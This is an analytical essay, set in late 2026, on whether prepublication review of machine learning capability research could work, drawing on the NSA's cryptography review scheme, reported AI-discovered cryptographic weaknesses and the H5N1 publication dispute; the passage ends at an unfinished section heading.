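# Could prepublication review of machine learning capability research work in practice?

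## What prepublication review is and what it would cover

In prepublication review, someone other than the authors checks a research result for danger before it becomes public. The reviewer can clear the result, ask for cuts, delay publication or block it. Ordinary peer review instead checks whether a paper is correct and worth reading, and in fast-moving fields it often happens after the paper is already online. Outside AI, United States law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default, and a 1951 act lets the government stop the publication of patent applications that involve national security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites both as precedents for a similar check on AI research under an international agreement.

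Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science that produces today's AI systems, expect one another to share advances so that others can test them and build on them. Early leaders of the field created this norm on purpose, according to Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Prepublication review would limit this sharing, so it matters a good deal which papers it would cover.

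### Capability research

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power or data. It includes work on better training methods and new architectures, which are ways of arranging the parts of a neural network. It also includes ways to improve a finished model's results by using more computation while it runs, for instance by having it work through a problem at length or try many answers and keep the best. Safety research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not.

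Nobody has settled exactly what counts as capability research. Scher would include frontier and general-purpose capability work and perhaps the design of AI chips, but leaves the exact line to others. Scher also separates controlled research, which authorities monitor, from banned research. Prepublication review belongs in the controlled category because researchers can do the work, but someone reviews the results before they are published.

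Suppose a university group writes a paper on a training method that brings a language model to the same quality with half the computation. Muon, a real method, has a similar reported gain. It is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's weights (its learned numbers) during training, and a rival to AdamW, the standard choice for most of the past decade. *Muon* (2025) found in experiments that the optimizer reached any given level of prediction error with 48–52% of the computation that AdamW needed. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) put the gain at 10–15% fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model learns from. That is a much smaller saving, since training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. A reviewer who had only the first paper on such a method would not know how much computation it saved.

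### One paper's path through review

The group must first submit its paper to a reviewer, and proposals differ on who that should be. In Scher's scheme, organisations and researchers whose work carries high risk send their results to a public authority, and automated classifiers might do the first sorting. Crootof lists other bodies that could weigh the risks against the benefits, including the research institution, an independent board and an international organisation.

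For what happens next, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives an unusually detailed procedure. Navaie wrote it for safety research, where papers can also contain hazardous details, but most of it carries over. A committee meets for each proposed restriction. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. (Giving the lead researcher a seat sits awkwardly with the idea of a check by someone else.) The members fill in and sign a form with five parts:

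- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether cuts or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of release the committee has chosen
- when, or under what condition, it will look again

If any part is missing, that alone is a reason to refuse the restriction. Publication is therefore the default, and whoever wants to hold something back must justify it. For the imaginary paper, even the first line of the form is hard to complete, because anyone who trains models could misuse a cheaper training method.

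The committee then has a range of decisions open to it.

| Decision | What happens to the imaginary paper |
|---|---|
| Publish | The group posts the paper, the code and a trained model. |
| Edit | The paper appears without the settings that make the method work at large scale. |
| Delay | The group announces that a result exists and publishes it after a set date, or once defences are ready. |
| Managed access | Vetted researchers receive the code and check the claim; everyone else gets a summary. |
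| Withhold | Nothing technical appears. |

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) sorts such choices by content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). A committee can combine these, for example by giving vetted researchers the full code now and the public an edited paper in six months. The most restrictive level on Navaie's release scale is a delay that ends when the risk has fallen or defences exist, so the scale does not include permanent withholding.

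Under this procedure, the committee publishes a log entry for each refusal, giving the level of restriction, the kinds of material withheld, the date of the next review and the names of the members who signed. Anyone may contest the decision, and a new committee then hears the challenge, with at least half its members having had no part in the first ruling. The log makes the committee accountable, but an entry recording that somebody has withheld a result on training efficiency also shows every rival laboratory where to look.

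A committee without legal power cannot stop authors from ignoring its decision and posting the paper on a preprint server that evening. When asked whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm, such as one that breaks encryption, mathematicians typically answered that they would post it immediately. Hagendorff (2019) repeats their reasoning in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*: "It's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do."

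### Idea, recipe and finished model

"Withholding the paper" can mean several things. Hagendorff's scale of availability runs from the idea alone through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. Three points on that scale matter most for capability research, and Muon illustrates all three.

Muon is based on a simple idea, which is to reshape each update to the weights so that no single direction dominates it. Making this work in a large model depends on the recipe. According to *MuonAll* (2025), a team scaled Muon up by adding weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and by carefully adjusting the size of the update for each parameter. The team used this recipe to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the model along with checkpoints saved during training. Since then, Zhipu AI has used Muon to train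 GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek has used it for DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A reviewer could have blocked the release of the model, the recipe or the idea separately, with different effects. Someone who has the model needs only the hardware to run it. Someone who has the recipe also needs data and a great deal of computing power. Someone who has only the idea must also rediscover the adjustments, which a competent laboratory may be able to do with some experiments. Withholding the model is the familiar case; OpenAI did it temporarily with GPT-2 in 2019. The issue is still current. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies worry about releasing models they already have. But withholding a model doesn't stop others from using a published method to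 train their own, and most of a training method's value lies in the idea and the recipe. Scher notes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure.

### Why a training method is unlike an exploit or a pathogen

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a capable developer can fill in. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An announcement that training costs can be halved, for example, would still help a competitor with every detail removed. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which drawing attention to an already public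 idea raises the risk, and warns that clumsy suppression can have the same effect.

The imaginary paper fits best under what Bostrom calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field adds to what people in general can do, and some of what they do with it turns out badly. A software exploit attacks a particular program, whose maker can usually repair it. A pathogen's genome describes one organism with known effects on the body. The halving method has no particular target, and it can hurt people only if a group adopts it, trains a model that the group could not otherwise have trained, and then misuses that model or loses control of it.

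*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of a gain in compute efficiency. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and a newly published method cuts that to $50 million. The access effect is that every group with a budget between those figures can now train the model. The performance effect is that a group with $100 million can now train a model that would previously have cost $200 million. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new dangerous ability first, and others reach it as efficiency improves further. Both effects also apply to beneficial models, such as a diagnostic model trained by a hospital.

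A reviewer therefore cannot identify a particular victim or a vendor to warn. In software security, whoever finds a dangerous flaw normally tells the maker first and the public after the repair. Hagendorff points out that for some machine learning results there may be no "patch" to wait for. Hagendorff supports risk assessment before publication for particular applications, such as synthetic video, but regards attempts to restrict foundational research as misguided because it has countless uses. This is a strong objection to holding back foundational work in general, but a weaker one to holding back a rare, very large jump in efficiency, provided reviewers can recognise one.

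### When the most optimistic group decides

Most authors presumably mean well, but leaving the decision to publish to them can still lead to harmful releases. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that good intentions are not enough when many groups hold the same result and each can release it alone. Each group's estimate of the value of publishing contains some error, so a harmful result will be released if even one group overestimates that value by enough.

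Let *p* be the chance that a single group wrongly judges a harmful result safe, and *N* the number of groups. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 groups each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a result, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%. The chance of publication is lower when groups share training and assumptions, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. *N*, which is 20 here, includes only groups that have found the result.

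A common review replaces 20 separate judgements with one. If the reviewers judge no better than a single group, the chance of a wrong release falls from 64% to 5%, provided all 20 groups comply. If five of the groups stay outside the review, the chance rises to about 26%.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, so a group in which any one member can block an action will tend to block it too often. Suppose each reviewer on a panel of three has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless paper for a dangerous one. If a single objection is enough, the panel stops 14% of harmless papers. If it decides by majority, it stops fewer than 1%.

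Some critics think the unilateralist's curse is overrated. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, objects to treating it as a flaw in agents as such, since people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. The original paper allows for this. In its model, careful agents demand a larger apparent benefit before acting when more agents are in the same position, though a laboratory rarely knows how many there are. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone outright. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom the institutions of the day tried to stop, and they mention Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a hard case for their principle.

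### For review, for openness, and what would settle it

Crootof argues for shared norms on when to hold research back, but warns that laboratories may use danger as a pretext for commercial secrecy. Navaie and Scher propose mechanisms for review. There are also arguments against restraint. Bostrom cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that openness in peacetime serves even a country's military strength better than secrecy does. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that restraint can concentrate power in a few rich laboratories and nations.

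Researchers have disagreed for years about whether work should be reviewed before publication. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit body, and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary company. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, report that the 20 researchers who answered a survey afterwards split into sizeable camps favouring openness in almost all cases, review before publication, or sharing within trusted groups. The respondents did agree that any restrictions should follow one standard across the field. The sample was small and admittedly unscientific.

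Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements largely to different factual beliefs about how great the risks are, whether restraint works, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. The fears that Mills reports have made the question of more dangerous systems less hypothetical than it was in 2019. Whether restraint works is the harder question, and it can be divided into five tests.

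1. **Does review catch the right papers?** Reviewers must pick the halving method out of a crowd of papers that promise similar gains, and let the rest through.
2. **Does it hold them?** The authors, their colleagues and the reviewers all know an idea that fits in a sentence.
3. **Does it buy useful time?** A delay is worth little if another group finds the method next month, or if nobody uses the interval to prepare.
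4. **Does it bind enough people?** A handful of groups outside the system can undo much of what it achieves.
5. **Does it cost less than it saves?** Every harmless paper that waits is a loss, and safety researchers rely on published methods too.

Weaknesses on different tests compound. If review covers half of the groups that produce dangerous papers and recognises half of the dangerous papers those groups submit, it holds back about a quarter of dangerous papers. Any leak or quick rediscovery shortens the delay on those.

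## Cryptography: government review of papers, from 1977 to 2026

The United States has tried prepublication review of academic papers on cryptography, the study of codes and encryption. The reviewer was the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects the secret communications of the United States. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful encryption methods, and the NSA had to decide what to do about papers it did not control.

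### A letter, a secrecy order and two grants

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), an appendix to a US National Academies report, traces the dispute to a symposium that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned for 1977. Before the event, Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to the IEEE that presenting certain cryptography papers might expose the institute and the authors to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA.

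The IEEE went ahead, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. Admiral B. R. Inman, the NSA's director, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

The government did use legal force in two other cases. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, an associate professor there. In April 1978 the Patent Office invoked the 1951 secrecy act. Davida could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disclosed the principles of the invention to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order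 for an inexpensive voice scrambler they had planned to sell. After loud public protest, the government withdrew the order on Davida's device in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler that October.

The NSA could also influence research less publicly, through its funding. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research at universities, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. The NSF official who made the agreement said the foundation would not accept a recommendation against funding without reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, an encryption method that still protects much of the internet. The NSA expected that the results, which did not yet exist, would seriously harm national security if openly published, and it suggested that both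 researchers contact the agency about funding instead.

The NSF funded both. Adleman's award, approved in December 1980, required him to notify the NSF of any results that might need classification, let it review them, and delay publication during the review. He no longer had to wait if the government had not decided within sixty days of receiving the material. If the government classified the work, he had to help secure the notes and papers.

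Rivest's employer, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that this wording conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. It also thought the clause unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated different wording, and Rivest's grant came through in September 1981, more than nine months after Adleman's.

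The sixty-day limit is the most useful detail in this episode for anyone designing a review today, because it puts the burden of a slow decision on the reviewer rather than the author. One weakness of the clause was that it relied on Adleman to recognise which results might be dangerous. An executive order of April 1982 kept that arrangement, leaving the grantee to make the first judgement about sensitivity.

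### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The group sought a way to meet the NSA's concerns without unduly hampering research or infringing free speech.

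The NSA worried that open papers might give foreign governments encryption that the agency would struggle to break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. It also worried that papers might reveal something that would help others break American codes. American equipment was slow to replace. According to Wallerstein, some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on others that would stay in service through 2030. But too much secrecy could also harm security by leaving businesses without the strong encryption they needed against fraud and sabotage.

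The group first considered a compulsory system, in which researchers would have to send the NSA every paper on cryptography, as the agency defined it, before publication. It rejected the idea partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The group recommended the voluntary system on a trial basis, and it worked as follows.

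1. The NSA consulted the relevant technical societies and decided which research areas to cover.
2. It invited authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
3. It returned each manuscript promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explained them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
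5. The author then decided what to publish. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

Under the procedure Navaie proposes for AI safety papers, a restriction fails if no reason is given for it. The NSA, by contrast, could withhold its reasons where explaining them would reveal a secret. Most of the appeal committee's five members came from outside the agency, but government officials chose all of them.

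Davida, a member of the group, wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. One objection was that basic research is hard to distinguish from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. Davida also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that the government needed controls.

### What 46 papers can show

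By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the scheme. The NSA saw national security implications in only two, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

That is a good record for an early trial, and it suggests that a competent reviewer need not hold back a field. It is much weaker evidence on whether the scheme caught dangerous papers, because the count covers only papers that authors chose to send, and those who expected trouble had the most reason not to send theirs. Authors also had little reason to object to the scheme, since they could submit to a journal on the same day and ignore the reviewer's answer.

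The NSA itself was not satisfied. It worried about the precedent, and because security review ran at the same time as peer review, it also worried that a journal's referees might already have read a paper by the time it objected. Most of all, it feared a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that would slip through review and do serious damage. The agency expected the danger to grow as private companies drew more researchers into the field.

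A clean record over 46 papers could not have shown that fear to be unfounded. If one cryptography paper in a hundred contained a serious breakthrough, the chance of seeing none in 46 papers would still be 0.99^46, or about 63%.

Wallerstein named three features of cryptography that anyone copying the scheme would have to consider. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was technically competent and used cryptography in its own work. Papers that would interfere with that work were rare. Wallerstein wrote that other sciences lacked these features, and that the government would therefore find it far harder to judge how any single paper in them would affect national security.

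Machine learning plainly fails the first condition. The second is harder to judge, because an agency that is very good at breaking codes may have no special ability to predict what a new training method will do.

### The weaknesses that two AI companies found

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced something close to the NSA's blockbuster, in a joint statement rather than a journal. They said that while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed.

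The companies also said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those standards are newer encryption methods that rely on different mathematics and should withstand attack by quantum computers.

According to the statement, both companies reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

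On 2 December the NSA had already publicly told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat.

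Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed the finding behind the warning. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had also received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main family of public-key methods now in use.

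All of this is publicly documented. It looks much like coordinated disclosure, except that nearly every organisation that uses encryption has to make the fix, rather than the software maker. Unlike a dangerous training method, these weaknesses already have a fix, which is to move to the post-quantum standards.

But the companies could not get people to act on the finding while keeping it entirely secret. Few organisations will rush an expensive migration without a reason, and giving one carried the risk Bostrom describes, that news of a result alone helps a competitor. A rival now knows that AI models found the weaknesses, that the weaknesses are mathematical, and that they lie outside NIST's post-quantum standards.

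### Outside review of the lattice results

Anthropic handled another set of results, on lattices, quite differently. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and several post-quantum standards rely on hard mathematical problems about them. The company sent its findings to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to which those cryptographers belong, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

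The group is only advisory, and its 21 members serve in a personal capacity. It advises researchers on how to disclose an advance and whom to contact, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026).

The results needed expert reading. The most prominent is an algorithm for quantum computers that attacks certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that NIST's standards use. Each such lattice has a number of components, *k*, and each component has a size, *n*. When *k* stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as

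n^O(log n)

The number of steps grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected, so making *n* larger adds less security than defenders had hoped. The standards use *n* = 256. On a naive reading of the formula, with logarithms to base 2 and every hidden constant set to one, the attack would take 256^8 (2^64) steps, which is alarmingly few by the standards of code-breaking.

CIRG estimated that, with the hidden constants included, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical. The standards also gain strength by raising *k* while leaving *n* at 256, so the new result does not directly address how they scale. The group recommended that everyone continue moving to post-quantum encryption, and added that it expects others to improve the attack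 soon.

A small panel of specialists took about two weeks to decide that the result was a theoretical advance rather than a practical danger, and Anthropic then published the paper. A reviewer without their training might well have blocked it because of the formula. The case is less informative about how review handles disagreement, because the panel never had to ask an author to withhold something the author wanted to release.

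Secrecy during those two weeks also had a downside. *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November, and a link to CIRG's new website set off rumours of a catastrophic break. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) notes the irony that people took the creation of a body for calm communication as evidence of disaster. Knodel's remedy is for journalists and commentators to be patient, which seems a lot to hope for. Each entry in a public log of withheld results, like the one in Navaie's procedure, could provoke the same reaction.

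### The reported pause and the rules under discussion

Much less is certain about what the NSA asked the companies to do. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported, from unnamed sources, that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinates with the NSA. Three days later Reuters reported that the NSA had also asked Google and described possible new rules, in a story Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Axios published its own account of the request, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

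The table gives the main claims that rest on unnamed sources.

| Reported event or plan | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has held back its cryptography work since October. | One source, in Geo News |
| In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that could break encryption. | The Information, as summarised by Faisal |
| Google's cryptography research came almost to a standstill in November. | Two sources, in Geo News |
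| The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. | Two sources, in Geo News |
| It is considering a first look at any significant code-breaking result found with AI. | Two sources, in Geo News |
| It is considering steps to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. | Two sources, in Geo News |
| The administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models. | VandeHei, without a named source |

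Reuters could not determine whether the NSA means these ideas as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Reuters judged that clearances, if the government imposed them, would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The government's model-testing programme was then voluntary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and "who sees what when". He thus gave strong public support to government control of code-breaking findings,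 but the remarks that Reuters quotes do not confirm a pause, and the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI does not mention one.

The NSA did not respond to Reuters. On 8 December it disputed reports of a pause request and said that it is not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Several news organisations have described the request, so it is unlikely to be pure invention, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

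The timing of the pause is also somewhat puzzling. If Anthropic stopped in October, the lattice results it shared in mid-November must have come from earlier work or fallen outside the pause. Either way, "cryptography research" in these reports may cover less than the phrase suggests.

The severity of the findings is also uncertain. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to Faisal, two sources told the *Financial Times* that the findings do not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA widely used for websites and banking.

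### Would a pause buy useful time?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports responsible disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Prepublication review affects disclosure, as does a first look, provided that the agency looks promptly and lets the work continue. A pause affects discovery itself, because it stops the result from being found.

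The case for withholding the methods is strong because each month that attackers lack them gives defenders time to migrate more systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Most organisations will take longer. When NIST announced in December 2022 that it was retiring SHA-1, an older method for making digital fingerprints of messages, it set the end of 2030 as the target for phasing it out.

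However, migration cannot protect data that an adversary has already copied. That data stays secret only while the adversary lacks the attack. For secrets that matter for decades, this is a reason to withhold the attack method long after most systems have migrated.

The argument for a pause on research also depends on the fear of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security. A pause would protect against theft in a way that publication rules cannot, because nobody can steal a finding that hasn't been made.

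Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies would be free to do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI cited a similar point by Goldwasser in their joint statement, which is about as close as they have come to objecting in public. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that both industry figures and independent experts argue that research controls would harm national security.

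Much of this disagreement depends on how a rival would get the attack. If it could only steal the result, each month of pause in America would delay it by about a month. If it were going to find the result itself next spring, the pause would not delay it, and American defenders would lose the warning that their own research could have given them. The two companies' separate discoveries suggest that laboratories with similar models can reach this kind of result independently, though their statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses.

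One of the sources in Geo News said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause probably used up less of that lead than the almost two-thirds these figures imply, because the estimates concern models in general and nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic stopped improving its models while it held back on cryptography. The pause may have delayed its search for weaknesses by two months without much reducing its ability to search.

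Losing that search could still be serious, because the replacement for today's encryption also needs testing. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a policy institute in Washington, makes a more general version of this argument in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026). He warns that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

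The lattice results are a concrete example of that worry. CIRG expects the attack on structured lattices to improve, and much of the world is now moving to cryptography based on them. The group wants AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent. A broad pause would stop that work during the migration.

The small team that the *New York Times* described would avoid part of this problem by continuing the research under tighter security. The newspaper also reported that the NSA has spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and guards the results closely. Such tests may well find a flaw, but they do little for outside confidence in the standards, because cryptographers trust a method after many independent people have openly tried to break it and failed.

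Clearances would also create a problem for American AI companies, which employ experts from around the world. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose the right to see their own work if it were classified. In 1980, MIT had objected to much weaker restrictions.

On the public evidence, withholding the methods was the right decision. A pause of a few weeks, while the government worked out what the findings meant and prepared its warning, also seems defensible. An open-ended pause is much harder to justify, because its harm grows every month and its benefit depends on foreign laboratories not making the same progress.

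### The NSA as an interested reviewer

The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it is not a neutral judge of research on code-breaking. One of its worries in 1982 was that open papers would help foreign governments get encryption it could not break. An agency that sees a new weakness first can warn the people who depend on the system, or secretly use the weakness against them.

Castro gives two reasons for distrust. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, encryption hardware for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken cryptographic protections, including by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

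The agency's conduct in December 2026 counts in its favour. It urged a rapid move away from the weak systems, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had reason to stay quiet.

It would be difficult to find a reviewer other than the NSA, which VandeHei describes as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The Study Group's scheme reduced the conflict of interest by letting authors appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority, and by leaving the final decision with the author. The reports of the 2026 proposals mention no appeal.

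## Virology: review boards, journals and withheld results

A single agency reviewed cryptography papers, but in the life sciences the work is divided among funders, universities, journal editors and, in the United States, a national advisory board. In December 2011 that board advised two leading journals to leave out the details of how scientists had made a dangerous form of bird flu. It had reversed that advice by the end of March 2012.

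### How the system grew

Before 2001, efforts to stop people from using biology as a weapon mostly concerned pathogens and who could hold or ship them. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed drew attention to published results too. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes two steps that followed in 2003. Early that year, an informal group of 32 journal editors, most of them based in America, agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Later that year, a US National Academies report named seven kinds of experiment that should have a security review before they began, including work that would make a vaccine useless, help a pathogen spread, or widen the range of species it infects.

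The report also led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Almost any biology research can be misused, so the board narrowed its focus to "dual-use research of concern", which it defined as work that could reasonably be expected to produce something others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment.

Reviewers can now examine an American project at three stages. A funder considers the proposal. A committee at the scientist's institution reviews work that may be dangerous, before it starts and while it is under way. When the scientist submits a paper, the journal's editors can consult biosecurity experts. NSABB advised the government on the hardest cases but had no power to block anything. Each stage depends a good deal on scientists recognising danger in their own work, which was also the weak point in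 the case of Adleman's cryptography grant.

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu is very dangerous to people who catch it but has not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research.

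The results were important to public health because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. They were also dangerous, since someone with the full details might be able to make and release such a virus.

News of the research was public before the board saw either paper. *H5N1*, an anonymous timeline on Tiki-Toki, reports that Fouchier gave a keynote talk at a flu conference in September 2011 and that two popular science magazines covered the work that month. NIH asked NSABB to review the manuscripts only around the end of September. By then the board could keep only the methods secret.

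CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* that in December the board recommended publishing both studies without key details, for fear that someone would use those details to create and release a highly dangerous virus. Only selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

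Nobody could carry this out, for reasons that Imperiale and Casadevall, both founding members of the board, explain in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018). Under a presidential directive of 1985, fundamental research in the United States is either open or classified. Classifying the papers was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories. They could not be redacted either, unless the government invoked export controls. The board (NSABB) acknowledged in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) a pressing need for a way to give sensitive results to people with a legitimate use for them, and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Tiered access to protein-design data is a more recent answer to the same need.

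In February 2012 the two teams clarified their findings at a World Health Organization meeting, where participants also discussed unpublished data. Participants favoured full publication once there was a plan for explaining the research to the public. Both teams then revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications. It added that this paper should not include any extra information that would allow someone to build a highly lethal virus able to spread through the air between mammals.

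Fouchier's paper would have remained unpublished if one objection had been enough to block it, as on some of the panels that Bostrom and colleagues warn about.

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which regarded sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology that required a licence under European rules. He applied under protest in April 2012, and a Dutch official granted the licence within a few days that month. Erasmus challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence. The board could only advise, so the export rules were the only legal power over publication that any government used.

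*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, roughly nine months after his conference talk.

### What changed between the two judgments
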